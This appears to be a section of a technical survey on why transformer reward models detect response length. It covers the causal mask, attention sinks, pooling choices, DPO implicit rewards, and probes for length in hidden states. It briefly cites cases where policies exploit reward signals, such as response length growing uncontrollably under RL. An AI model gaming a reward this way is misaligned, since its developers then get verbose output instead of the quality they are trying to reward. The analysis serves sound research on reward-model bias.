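A fixed opening marker would supply a linear cue even here. When attention is uniform over m tokens, the marker's value vector enters the average with weight 1/m, and because this vector is the same in every sequence, its contribution doesn't average out to zero. Like the hand-built signal, this contribution shrinks as 1/m, so later positions are harder to tell apart.

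In a bidirectional network without position encodings, every token attends to all L tokens of the sequence. The variance is therefore d²σ⁴/L at every position and can't be used to tell where a token is. But because the variance changes with L, such a network could still carry a trace of the text's total length, which is the quantity that matters for a reward model.

Part of this pattern remains after training. Chi and colleagues also pretrained a transformer without position encodings on OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages. In its lowest layer, the variance still fell with position much as the formula predicts. The higher layers departed from the formula, perhaps because they rely more on meaning than on position.

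### Trained networks without position encodings

In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with no position encoding. The largest reached a perplexity of 13.10 (lower means better predictions of text). The same model reached 13.05 with learned position vectors and 12.51 with ALiBi, which lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the tokens.

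They then probed the hidden states after each layer with a two-layer ReLU network that assigned every token to one of 1,024 positions, and measured the average distance between the predicted and true positions. (Always guessing the middle would give an error of 256.) After the first layer, the probe did no better than a random baseline. By the fourth, it could detect position, and by the middle of the network it was about as accurate as on the model with learned position vectors, and more accurate than on the ALiBi model. It was more accurate near the beginning of a sequence than near the end, as we would expect if the underlying signal resembles 1/m. In the last few layers, position became much harder to recover in all the models.

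The probe contains a ReLU, as it does in Chi and colleagues' work, so these results concern whether the information can be decoded by any means, not only linearly. Chi and colleagues suggest that the variance at the first layer is so small at most positions that training a probe on it is difficult. If so, the information may be present there with very little amplification, even though the probe fails to decode it.

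Haviv and colleagues conjecture that causal attention lets the network estimate how many tokens come before the current one. To test this, they trained a bidirectional network to fill in masked words in sequences of 128 tokens. It reached a perplexity of 4.06 with learned position vectors but failed to learn without them, with a perplexity of 147. This fits the conjecture, but a bidirectional network without position encodings also has no information about word order, and that alone would ruin its predictions.

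They also shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen token, and the loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. They take this as evidence that the causal model uses the positional information it has acquired. The result shows that the model uses word order, but shuffling doesn't change the number of preceding tokens, so the test can't show whether the model uses the count.

Kazemnejad and colleagues offer some evidence that a transformer without position encodings may not use the token count much. They trained models with about 107 million parameters, with and without position encodings, and compared their attention weights on the same inputs. The models without encodings attended most like those with T5's relative bias, which adjusts each attention score by a learned amount for the distance between the tokens, and least like those with absolute or rotary encodings. So training can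 produce a network that mainly uses distances even though the architecture allows it to compute absolute positions. Similar attention weights don't rule out a count in the hidden states, which is what a reward head would need.

### Similarity between neighboring states

Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, propose a different cue. The attention output at position 101 averages almost the same tokens as the output at position 100, so the two vectors point in similar directions. The outputs at positions 100 and 200 have less in common. For uniform attention over value vectors of equal length at right angles to one another, the cosine of the angle between the outputs at positions i and j, with i smaller than j, is

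√(i/j)

which is 0.95 for positions 100 and 110, 0.71 for 100 and 200, and 0.32 for 100 and 1,000.

To measure the pattern, Zuo and colleagues checked how often the nearer of two earlier tokens also had the more similar vector. Word vectors scored about 0.5 before the first layer, which is chance. After one layer of causal attention, the score rose to between 0.97 and 0.99 in untrained networks and between 0.80 and 0.95 in networks trained on four tasks with digits, such as adding numbers or reversing a string. The pattern did not appear in a network with bidirectional attention. In the last layer of the trained networks, the score was still between 0.76 and 0.85. The same measure applied to vector size, the cue Chi and colleagues proposed, gave last-layer scores from 0.43 to 0.85, so that cue alone seems a poor explanation for how these trained networks represent position. The networks had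 10.6 million parameters and mostly read inputs of 9 to 22 tokens, so the finding may not extend to models that read hundreds of tokens.

The two groups disagree about untrained networks. Zuo and colleagues trained a four-layer ReLU probe on the hidden states of an untrained network. It performed badly, so they concluded that such networks contain no fixed information about absolute position. Chi and colleagues' probe succeeded on an untrained network. The results may differ because of how the probes were tested. Zuo and colleagues trained theirs on sequences of the digits 5 to 9 and tested it on sequences of the digits 0 to 4, so anything it had learned about particular digits would make its predictions worse. Chi and colleagues drew new random vectors for every sequence, so their probe had no particular tokens to learn.

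It is also unclear how much similarity between neighbors could help a reward head. Similarity is a relation between two hidden states, but the reward head receives only one. In Zuo and colleagues' best probes, the input was each vector's similarity to the vector at the last position, in sequences that were all 32 tokens long. That measures distance from the end, which is always zero for the last token. To get a total count, the network would have to compare its current state with a reference state at the beginning. For uniform attention, the similarity between positions 1 and m is 1/√m, so this signal also flattens out as m grows.

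### Rotary embeddings and the mask together

Most current reward models start from language models that use rotary embeddings and a causal mask. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Behind RoPE*, prove that the mask can make attention scores depend on position, tending to favor nearby tokens, even in a network without parameters. They also find that the mask distorts the purely relative patterns of rotary embeddings into ones that depend on absolute position.

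Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured this dependence in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They predicted each head's attention from the distance between two tokens, with a free parameter for every possible distance, then checked how much adding the absolute positions improved the prediction. When they switched off the causal mask, the average improvement fell to 35% of its original size in Llama-3.2-3B, 12% in Mistral-7B and 9% in Qwen-2.5-3B. The mask therefore seems to account for most of the effect, and Ruscio and colleagues attribute the rest to position-dependent content in the hidden states. The split is approximate because the models were trained with the mask on.

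The effect was largest at the beginning, with the measure between 0.25 and 0.31 for the first five positions and about 0.003 beyond position 200 in all three models. Ruscio and colleagues explain this with the softmax denominator, which gains one term at each position. If a head gives much less weight to distant tokens, the extra terms soon stop mattering. For example, if each step back halves a token's e^(s_ij), the denominator is already within 0.1% of its limit after ten tokens, so it is almost the same at position 100 as at position 200. The denominator can keep providing information about position only if the head attends broadly or gives a particular early token a very large weight.

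Real models have heads of the second kind. In Qwen-2.5-3B, Ruscio and colleagues found heads that put about 99% of their attention on the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. In Llama and Mistral, the first token is normally the opening marker. Because it can attend only to itself, its hidden state was identical across the eight prompts they tested, and its vector was about 14 times as long as a typical one later in the sequence. So these models already have the constant reference point that Kazemnejad and colleagues' construction needs.

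A preference for the first token can also make the count more nearly linear. Suppose a head's e^(s_ij) for the first token is K times as large as for each of the others. The weight on the first token is then

K / (K + m − 1)

Uniform attention is the case K = 1. The table compares it with K = 1,000.

| Tokens read (m) | Weight on the first token, K = 1 | Weight on the first token, K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
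| 10 | 0.1 | 0.991 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.910 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.834 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.500 |
| 1,100 | 0.0009 | 0.476 |

With K = 1,000, moving from 1,000 to 1,100 tokens changes the weight by 0.024, compared with 0.00009 under uniform attention. A straight line through the weights for positions 1 to 1,000 explains 97% of the variance in m, compared with 6% under uniform attention. In principle, a single attention head could therefore provide a nearly linear count without help from later layers. This calculation assumes that all the other tokens have equal scores, which they won't in real text. Ruscio and colleagues did not test whether sink heads carry such a count.

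Researchers tested whether position depends on a single direction in the hidden states of Llama-3.2-1B. Removing the direction that best predicted position reduced the dependence of attention on absolute position by only 3%, while disabling 52 randomly chosen attention heads reduced it by 17%. This suggests that positional information is spread over many directions, or that much of it arises again in each layer's softmax.

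Other evidence suggests that the mask gives only partial information about position. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) describes an experiment in which the training data favored particular positions. Networks with rotary or sinusoidal encodings could learn a preference for either end of the sequence. A network with only a causal mask learned a preference for the beginning but not the end, and the paper concludes that the mask is not a full position encoding. A signal like 1/m would produce the same failure, since it barely changes between neighboring positions late in a sequence. But a rough count is enough for a reward model to tell which of two responses is longer when they differ by dozens or hundreds of tokens, as the responses in a preference pair often do.

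## Why scoring from the final token exposes length

A causal transformer can keep at least a rough count of the tokens it has processed. That count can affect the score if the reward head uses a hidden state that contains it. Most reward models use only the last token's state. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) points out that this state already gathers information from the entire response. If the prompt has p tokens and the response has T, the last token is at position p + T.

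### Why the prompt cancels

The loss compares only responses to the same prompt, so the difference between their final token positions equals their difference in length. Across different prompts, position is a poor guide to response length. A 50-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt ends at position 1,050, while a 400-token answer to a 20-token prompt ends at position 420. The derivation below does not come from a published source, but it needs only the linear head and the Bradley–Terry loss.

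Suppose the final-token state contains position in linear form, as c(p + T)u, where u is a direction of unit length and c is a constant. Call the rest of the state g. The score is then

r = c(p + T)(w·u) + w·g + b

and the difference between responses A and B to the same prompt is

r_A − r_B = c(T_A − T_B)(w·u) + w·(g_A − g_B)

The prompt length p cancels when the loss subtracts one score from the other, so the network doesn't have to compute where the prompt ended or how long the response is. For the two answers about the sky, with 20 and 120 tokens, the length term is 100c(w·u) whether the prompt has 6 tokens or 6,000.

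What the head learns about length on one prompt also carries over to others. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, work out how one training step on a preference pair changes the score of an unrelated response. If only the head changes, the score changes by

η s h_new · (h_chosen − h_rejected)

where η is the learning rate and s is a positive number that is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly. Putting the position term into this formula shows that the score gap between two new responses, A and B, changes by

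η s c² (T_A − T_B)(T_chosen − T_rejected)

plus terms for everything else in the states. Neither prompt's length appears. If the longer answer about the sky wins, the head moves towards favouring the longer answer to a question about tax law too. A cue such as "mentions scattering" has no such reach. However, politeness or Markdown would transfer in the same way if they moved h in a consistent direction, so this is an advantage over cues tied to a topic and not over every other cue.

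The cancellation is exact only if c is the same for both responses. Transformers normalize the size of the final hidden state before applying the head, so c will vary somewhat with the rest of the state. A large length term would also not prove that removing the length signal changes the score by that amount. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) splits the scores of two reward models exactly into contributions from each layer's attention step and feed-forward network. These contributions did not predict how the score changed when Nadaf swapped a component's output between the chosen and the rejected response (average rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.03).

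### When prompt length matters

The prompt does not cancel if the position signal is curved. For an untransformed 1/m signal, which is the form uniform attention produces, the difference between the two responses is

1/(p + T_A) − 1/(p + T_B) = (T_B − T_A) / ((p + T_A)(p + T_B))

This formula is also a derivation, not a published result. The prompt length is now in the denominator, so the same difference in response length produces a weaker signal after a longer prompt. The table shows how much three kinds of signal differ between responses of 200 and 400 tokens. The third is the attention weight on the first token when that token's e^(s_ij) is 1,000 times as large as any other's.

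| Prompt length | Linear count | 1/m | Weight on the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 0.00133 | 0.103 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.00012 | 0.038 |
| 4,000 | 200 | 0.00001 | 0.007 |

A linear head applies the same weights to every prompt, so it cannot make up for the loss. If reward models get length from this kind of signal, their reliance on length should fall as prompts grow. For a pure 1/m signal, it should fall by a factor of about 11 as prompts grow from 100 to 1,000 tokens. The short-rule explanation doesn't imply this decline, since the rule is equally short for every prompt.

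No published test of this prediction seems to exist, though the data are easy to collect. Researchers could group prompts into short and long and compute the within-prompt correlation that Singhal and colleagues used for each group. It would be better to measure how many points the score rises per hundred tokens, since a correlation also depends on how much else varies. But long prompts often ask for different things than short ones, such as summaries of a document, so a cleaner test would keep the same two responses and add irrelevant text to the prompt. The extra text might weaken every cue, so the test should also include another cue, such as politeness, and check whether the effect of length shrinks more than the effect of that cue.

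A negative result would be harder to interpret. Later layers may have turned 1/m into a nearly linear count, or the network may count from the marker that opens the response instead of from the start of the sequence. A head that attended uniformly to that marker and the response would give the marker a weight of 1/(T + 1), which does not depend on p.

### What other pooling methods keep

Developers can also compute the score from several hidden states by pooling them into one vector. To compare the options, suppose every token's last-layer state includes the term cju, where j is the token's position. The table gives the part of the score difference that comes from length, divided by c(w·u).

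| Pooling | Length part of the difference |
|---|---|
| Final token | T_A − T_B |
| Mean over the response | (T_A − T_B)/2 |
| Sum over the response | (T_A − T_B)(p + (T_A + T_B + 1)/2) |
| Classification token at the start | 0 |

Mean pooling does not remove length information from the head's input. It keeps half of the difference, and the prompt still cancels, whether or not the average includes the prompt's tokens. With a 1/m signal and responses of 200 and 400 tokens, mean pooling over the response gives a slightly larger difference than the final token after a 100-token prompt (0.0015 against 0.0013) and a smaller one after a 1,000-token prompt (0.00007 against 0.00012).

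Sum pooling exposes length most. The difference between the sums for short and long responses grows with the length of the prompt, and sum pooling exposes length even if the hidden states don't contain position. If every state includes the same vector v, the sum over a response of T tokens includes Tv, which gives an exact token count. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value of each entry, also exposes length without position information, because a larger sample tends to have a larger maximum. For independent normal values, the expected maximum is about 2.75 standard deviations for 200 tokens and 2.97 for 400.

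Bidirectional networks commonly use classification-token pooling, in which the head reads a special token at the beginning that can attend to the whole text. This token's position never changes, so any information about length has to reach it through attention, for example through an average whose weights depend on the total number of tokens. The DeBERTa-based reward model that Fein and colleagues tested is bidirectional. In a causal model, a token at the beginning would be useless for scoring because it cannot attend to the response.

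Published comparisons of pooling in reward models mostly report accuracy. With LLaMA-7B, *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) found that the last token worked best and max pooling worst. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) used reward signals to select the best of several sampled responses, and averaging over tokens did worse than using the last token on seven of eight safety measures. These results help explain why developers score from the last token, but neither comparison isolates the effect of length.

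The closest evidence on length comes from *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026), which trained reward models on about 40,500 preference pairs, changing only the pooling method, and tested them on RM-Bench. The correct response has the more elaborate style in the benchmark's easy split, and the incorrect response has it in the hard split. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Base model | Final token, easy | Final token, hard | Mean, easy | Mean, hard |
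|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 79.1 | 34.7 | 79.4 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.6 | 35.0 | 91.5 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.1 | 34.8 | 86.0 | 43.6 |

Mean pooling narrowed the gap between the splits from 58 to 42 points for Qwen3-8B and from 59 to 50 for Qwen3-4B, but widened it from 44 to 50 for Phi-3.5-mini. The benefit for Qwen3-4B seems fragile, since accuracy on the hard split was only 34.8% when Miao and colleagues added a few transformer layers before the mean. Their full method, which mixes final-token, mean and attention pooling, raised Phi-3.5-mini's overall accuracy from 58.0% to 59.8% but reduced its accuracy on the hard split to 21.1%, which indicates greater dependence on style.

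This is weak evidence about length in either direction. RM-Bench varies Markdown along with length, and the heads in these models were small neural networks instead of linear layers. A nonlinear head could linearize a 1/m signal by itself, and with such a head the prompt no longer cancels exactly.

### End markers, padding and truncation

When the head reads an end-of-sequence marker, the marker's own contribution cancels between the two responses, because both end in the same token. The difference then comes from what attention gathered from earlier tokens and from any position signal. If the head reads the last ordinary token instead, the difference also depends on whether a response happens to end in a full stop, a bracket or a word. Scoring from the marker should therefore make length somewhat easier to detect, though nobody seems to have measured this. *Everyone Deserves A Reward*, however,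 reports clearly worse results from the marker than from the last ordinary token, and suggests that preference training was too small for LLaMA to learn a good representation of the marker.

The training loss uses only the reward model's score at the final token, so the scores at earlier tokens have no trained meaning. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, computed the score at every token of a short summary. The scores were around −5 for the first few tokens, 0.24 at the final question mark and 0.65 at the end marker. In all their models, scores before the marker were almost always negative. Checking whether the score climbs from token to token is therefore a poor test for length bias, because the earlier scores are untrained and the jump at the end reflects the end of the text more than the number of tokens.

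Padding should not affect length bias if the code handles it correctly. Padding after the response cannot influence a causal model's earlier states. Padding before the prompt could shift positions, but Huang and colleagues found that, with the attention mask adjusted to ignore it, it changed scores by an average of 0.0005 points in a model whose scores had a standard deviation of about 1.9. An error is more likely when developers use the same token for padding and for the end marker. Code that looks for the first padding token and steps back by one then selects the last ordinary token instead of the marker. Huang and colleagues advise against sharing the token because training code usually ignores padding, so the policy may never learn to produce the end marker and may keep writing.

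Truncation can remove the length cue or make it much stronger. Suppose the limit is 4,096 tokens, as in Miao and colleagues' training. If both responses in a pair exceed it, their final tokens are at the same position. If only one exceeds it, only that response lacks an end marker and stops mid-sentence. This gives the head a yes-or-no cue to which response is longer, even if the network cannot count.

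In reinforcement learning, the rule for scoring unfinished responses can create its own length preference. Huang and colleagues capped summaries at 53 tokens and gave any summary without an end marker a fixed score of −1, on a scale where human-written reference summaries averaged 0. They note that this encourages concise summaries. A policy trained this way could write shorter responses even if its reward model favoured longer ones.

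### Rewards without a head

Length can affect a reward by an entirely different route if there is no reward head. In direct preference optimization (DPO), developers train the policy itself on preference pairs, and the reward is implicit in its probabilities:

r = β Σ_t log( π(y_t) / π_ref(y_t) )

Here π(y_t) is the probability the trained model gives to token t of the response, given everything before it, π_ref(y_t) is the probability from the model before this training, and β is a constant. The reward is a sum over tokens. If the logarithms average δ over a response of T tokens, the reward is βTδ, so length multiplies the average.

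*Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2023) illustrates the problem with sequences of 5 and 15 tokens in which every token is worth 1. Summing favours the longer sequence by 15 to 5, while averaging gives a tie. If every token were worth −1, the sum would favour the shorter sequence. Whether a sum favours longer or shorter sequences therefore depends on the sign of the average token value.

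This may explain why length bias in implicit rewards varies with where the responses come from. Citing work by Park and colleagues, Lamparth and colleagues report that DPO's implicit reward correlates only weakly with length on preference data like its training set, but substantially on responses sampled from the trained policy. When the policy writes the response, the expected value of each logarithm is

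Σ_v π(v) log( π(v) / π_ref(v) )

where v runs over all possible next tokens. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, and it is never negative. Each additional token therefore raises the reward on average or leaves it unchanged. No such guarantee applies to text from another source. Huang and colleagues found that the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected responses generally fell during DPO training. They start at zero, so many of the sums must have become negative, and negative sums tend to count against longer responses.

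*LaSeR* (2025) shows the pattern on a policy's own samples. For 32 solutions to one competition mathematics problem, the implicit reward rose with the number of tokens in every case. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) describes a related failure in reinforcement learning, in which almost every token received a non-negative reward and response length grew uncontrollably. Assigning a single reward for the whole sequence to the end marker stopped the growth.

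Implicit rewards also generalize differently from scores from a linear head. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from the same six language models on the same chat data. The models with a head were more accurate on new responses from the same source (75.2% against 64.6%) and on paraphrased or translated ones (66.5% against 60.2%), but less accurate on mathematics and code (62.1% against 72.0%). They conclude that implicit rewards depend more on the particular tokens in a response. They also trained heads on the hidden states of all intermediate tokens and found that using those states did not explain the gap. They did not measure which kind of reward relies more on length.

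Summing over tokens gives implicit rewards a length bias even if the hidden states contain no token count. A length bias in a DPO-trained model is therefore poor evidence that length is easy to read from its hidden states. Some developers average over tokens instead. *Limite 1B* (2026), for example, divides the implicit reward by the number of tokens in the response. The average can still vary with length, because the network can use position when it predicts each token.

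## How accurately length can be read before reward training

The availability explanation holds only if length can be read from the final-token state before the model sees any preference pairs, because the first steps of reward training can only use what that state already contains. Researchers have made similar measurements, but in older networks, at other tokens or for other kinds of length.

### Sentence length as a probing task

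Sentence length was among the first properties researchers probed for. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016), Adi, Kermany and colleagues turned Wikipedia sentences of 5 to 70 words into single vectors and trained a classifier to predict from each vector which of eight length ranges the sentence fell into. With vectors from an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) trained to reproduce its input, the classifier reached 82% to 87% accuracy, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common range.

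The classifier still predicted sentence length with 45% to 65% accuracy from a plain average of the word vectors, which surprised the researchers. When they replaced every word with a random one, accuracy fell only slightly, so the classifier wasn't mainly relying on words typical of long sentences. They believe one of the main reasons is that the average vector shrinks as sentences get longer, because roughly independent word vectors partly cancel out. Chi and colleagues later found the same cue in untrained transformers, but a linear reward head can't use it directly.

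Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) included sentence length among the ten probing tasks in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*. They also addressed the risk that a probe for another property may be detecting length instead. Long sentences tend to have deeper grammatical trees, so they sampled sentences to remove the correlation between length and tree depth. A classifier given only the sentence length then identified tree depth 18.1% of the time, compared with 17.9% for always guessing the most common depth.

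*Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model* (2020) used linear probes to look for 68 linguistic features in BERT, most of which correlated strongly with sentence length. The probes did best on the groups of features most sensitive to length, so a probe that seems to detect grammatical complexity may be detecting length. At every layer, the probes were considerably less accurate for average word length than for sentence length, although the two are about equally simple to define. This is weak evidence that length is more available than other simple properties, because it compares length with only one of them.

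*Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021) found that positional information fades through BERT's layers, but the tokens ending a sentence keep part of it. That would make length easier to detect for a reward model that computes its score from the final token. But BERT adds position vectors to its input and has no causal mask, so current reward models may behave differently.

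Researchers still probe for sentence length, often using broad categories. In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026), for example, linear probes sort sentences into short, medium and long. Even perfect accuracy on these three classes wouldn't show that hidden states encode the difference between 300 tokens and 350.

### At the last generated token

The measurement closest to what a reward head needs comes from Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, which is mainly about training language models to write responses of a requested length. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer 100 prompts in Chinese and English that asked for between 128 and 512 words. At each of the 28 layers, they fitted two ridge regressions (linear regressions that penalize large coefficients) to predict how many words the model actually wrote, one from the hidden state of the first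 generated token and the other from that of the last. They tested each regression on held-out responses.

At the first token, the correlation between predicted and actual length was negligible in the early layers and rose sharply around layer 10. Zhang and colleagues describe high accuracy at the last token from layer 2 onward. They plot the correlations but don't give numerical values.

They also probed two further-trained versions of the model, though only the original resembles the usual starting point for reward training. One version was trained by reinforcement learning to hit requested lengths, and the other, the LARFT version, was also trained to count the words in its own output. The LARFT version had the highest correlations overall, but this is hard to interpret because each version wrote its own responses. A model that follows length instructions better writes responses closer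 to the requested length, so their length is easier to predict from any state that contains the requested number, even if the model's counting hasn't improved.

The requested number is a possible confound for the original model too, since a probe at the last token could pick up the request instead of a count. This is unlikely in the early layers, because a probe at the first token finds almost nothing before about layer 10, even though the prompt contains the same request. The probe at layer 2 of the last token is therefore probably using that token's position. In the later layers, where the reward head reads, the probe could be using both the position and the request.

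A high correlation can still leave large errors. If lengths are spread evenly between 128 and 512 words, a correlation of 0.9 means a typical error of about 48 words. That is small enough to rank two responses that differ by 200 words, but not two that differ by 20. However, each probe had only 80 training responses for a state of 3,584 numbers, so a larger sample might well give better predictions.

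Zhang and colleagues' probe at the last token suggests that language models have information about length but fail to use it, contrary to the researchers' starting premise that models lack an internal representation of length. In a separate experiment, training models only to report the word counts of texts hardly changed how well they wrote to a requested length. Scores out of 100 went from 46.0 to 46.8 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 40.9 to 40.7 for Llama-3.2-3B.

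### Predicting the length of a response in advance

In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the combined hidden states of all layers in three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One probe predicted the response's length in tokens from the last token of the prompt, before the response began. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its average error with Llama-3.1-8B was 42.3 tokens, compared with 58.7 for always guessing the median length.

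Some of that error is unavoidable because the model samples its words at random, so the same prompt can produce responses of different lengths. Merzouk and colleagues drew ten responses to each prompt and found that predicting one response's length from the median length of the other nine gave an average error of 34.8 tokens. The probe therefore achieved 69% of the reduction in error that this near-optimal prediction achieved over a constant guess. Across the five datasets of ordinary questions, the probe's error was between 57% and 88% of the constant guess's error.

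A second probe predicted, at each token of the response, how many tokens remained. On the same model and dataset, its average error was 36.6 tokens, compared with 70.2 for a constant guess and 44.0 for taking the first probe's prediction and subtracting one at each token. The estimate also changed with content, rising by an average of 73 tokens in Qwen3-4B when the model wrote "Wait", though the probe may just have learned to give that word a large weight.

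Neither prediction lets a reward head favor the longer of two responses. The hidden state at the end of the prompt is the same for both responses in a preference pair, so any prediction of length it contains cancels in the loss. The number of tokens still to come is zero at the end of every response, whatever its length, so a reward head that used exactly this quantity would learn nothing about length from the final-token state.

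The number of tokens still to come also seems to become readable deeper in the network than the number already written. In Qwen3-4B, the error in predicting the remaining tokens decreased mostly across the middle third of the network, and Zhang and colleagues' predictions from the first token similarly improved around layer 10. Their probe for the length of a finished response already worked at layer 2. Predicting how much a model will write requires some processing of the question, while the number of tokens so far depends only on position.

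### A count that lies on a curve

A linear probe can succeed even if the network does not represent length along a straight line. The clearest example is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published October 2025), which studies line breaks. In text with a fixed line width, predicting where a line breaks requires knowing the number of characters since the last break. Gurnee and colleagues reformatted prose to widths between 15 and 150 characters and looked for this count in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

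After the network's second layer, a linear probe explained 98.5% of the variance in the number of characters in the current line. That would be a typical error of about 5 characters if the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, and a set of classifiers, one for each count, also had an error of 5. But when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states at each count, the 150 averages lay along a curve that twisted through six dimensions. When they replaced the part of the state in those dimensions with the average for another count, the model broke the line at a different place, so the model uses the curve.

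A simpler curve shows how both findings can be true. Suppose counts T from 0 to 150 were evenly spaced along a half circle, with coordinates cos(πT/150) and sin(πT/150). A linear regression on the two coordinates would explain 98.6% of the variance in T, all of it through the cosine. A probe result of 98.5% is therefore consistent with either a straight line or a half circle. But on the half circle, a reward head that used the cosine would respond unevenly to length. Going from 0 to 10 characters changes the cosine by 0.02, while going from 70 to 80 changes it by 0.21, so the second increase would affect the score almost ten times as much.

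A curve also allows the head's score to peak at a middle length instead of only rising or falling with length. In the half-circle example, a head that put its weight on the sine would score medium-length responses higher than both short and long ones. Treating length as a single direction u in the hidden state is therefore only an approximation.

Gurnee and colleagues attribute the curve to the need for precision. The model has to tell 42 characters from 43, because one character can decide whether a word fits. If all counts lay on a straight line, spaced widely enough to stand out from noise, the vectors for high counts would have to be very long, and normalization would undo much of the spacing by rescaling them. A curve through several dimensions keeps neighboring counts apart without long vectors. Ranking a 200-token response against a 400-token one doesn't require such precision, so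 a count of response length might have a simpler shape.

Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line using several attention heads in its first layer. These heads attend to the previous line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spread their attention over recent tokens. Together they estimate the number of tokens and multiply it by about four, the average number of characters per token, with a correction for long and short tokens. A trained model can thus count from a marker at the beginning of a passage, and a reward model might count the same way from the marker that opens a response. The hidden state of each line break also contains the width of the line it ends, much as an end marker would have to contain the length of the response.

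Line breaks are common in the training text, and counting characters helps a model predict them, but it is less obvious what a language model gains from accurately counting the tokens in a response. The range is also different, since 150 characters are only about 40 tokens. Even the well-developed character count depends partly on content. Inserting "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes, drew some of the counting heads' attention away from the line breaks and disrupted the model's prediction.

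### What "nearly linear" can mean

How well a straight line fits also depends on the range of lengths. Suppose the final-token state contained a single noise-free signal proportional to T, to the logarithm of T or to 1/T. The table gives the share of the variance in T that a straight-line fit to each signal would explain, for lengths spread evenly over three ranges. The values are calculated from these assumptions rather than measured.

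| Signal | 1 to 1,000 tokens | 100 to 1,000 tokens | 200 to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| log T | 76% | 93% | 99% |
| 1/T | 6% | 71% | 97% |

All three look linear over a narrow range. Zhang and colleagues requested 128 to 512 words in their prompts, and over that range even a pure 1/T signal would have an absolute correlation of 0.94 with T. High correlations in their experiment would therefore not establish that the state is linear in T.

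The form of the signal affects which pairs show a length bias. With a signal linear in T, 100 extra tokens change the score by the same amount at any length. With a logarithmic signal, going from 100 to 200 tokens changes it as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. If the signal is the logarithm of the token's position, counted from the start of the prompt, a longer prompt weakens the effect, as it does with a 1/m signal. The signals for responses of 200 and 400 tokens differ by 0.51 after a 100-token prompt and by 0.15 after a 1,000-token prompt.

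Gurnee and colleagues identified ten features, each active over a range of character counts. The ranges grew wider as the counts rose, which hints at a scale closer to logarithmic than linear. If response length works the same way, a probe's errors will be larger for long responses, and a single average error will hide this. Training a probe on responses of 100 to 300 tokens and testing it on responses of 600 to 1,000 would be a stricter test than a single fit. If the probe relied on a curved signal, its estimates for the longer responses should be consistently too high or consistently too low.

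### Ruling out other explanations for a good probe

A probe that reads thousands of numbers can fit its training examples by chance, or it can rely on a response's overall length without tracking how much of it remains. To check for chance fits, Merzouk and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on hidden states paired with shuffled remaining token counts. Its error was 66.5 tokens, close to the 70.2 of a constant guess, while the real probe's error in that run was 34.5. They also shuffled the counts only within each response, which preserved its overall length but not the place of each token. The error was 67.6, so the real probe must have followed progress through the response.

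Shuffling doesn't show what information the probe uses, so Merzouk and colleagues also predicted response length from the prompt's length and words, without hidden states. The error was 50.5 tokens, which is half as much improvement over a constant guess as the first probe achieved. A similar baseline for the final token could use the response's formatting and relative word frequencies, but not raw word counts, because they add up to the length.

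Another check is to test a probe on a dataset it wasn't trained on. Merzouk and colleagues included two artificial tasks in which the model counted up or down to a given number. Probes trained on these tasks beat a constant guess in only 2 of 28 tests on other datasets, compared with 29 of 44 for probes trained on ordinary questions. A probe for counting down, for instance, can do well by reading the current number, which is useless on any other text. Similarly, a length probe trained on essays might read signs of a concluding paragraph.

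Another control removes a suspected cue from the hidden states before training the probe. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used it to check whether a correctness probe relied on prompt length. The probe predicted from the end of the prompt whether Qwen3-4B would solve a programming task. Its AUC, the probability that a solved task gets a higher prediction than an unsolved one, was 0.881, where 0.5 is chance. Prompt length alone gave 0.657. Di Cicco then regressed each number in the hidden state on prompt length, fitting on the training tasks alone to keep information from the test tasks out of the probe. After subtracting the part that length predicted and training the probe on the remainder, the AUC fell only to 0.842.

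The same procedure could show whether a probe for politeness or accuracy depends on response length. However, it removes only the linear part of length. In the half-circle example, the sine is uncorrelated with T, so the subtraction would leave it unchanged, and a nonlinear probe could still recover how far a response was from medium length. To remove more, the regression would have to include terms such as log T and T².

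The availability explanation depends on how accurately a linear probe can recover response length from the last-layer state of the final token, before reward training, when content is matched. No published study seems to have measured this. Zhang and colleagues come closest, but they didn't match content or report errors in tokens. Matching content means using long and short versions of the same answer, so that the probe can't rely on long responses covering more points. The test should use prompts the probe has not seen and report how often the probe correctly ranks two responses to the same prompt by length, for small and large differences. Running the same test for politeness, Markdown and other cues would show whether length is unusually easy to read. None of these studies of causal language models made that comparison.

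## Finding and removing the length direction in trained reward models

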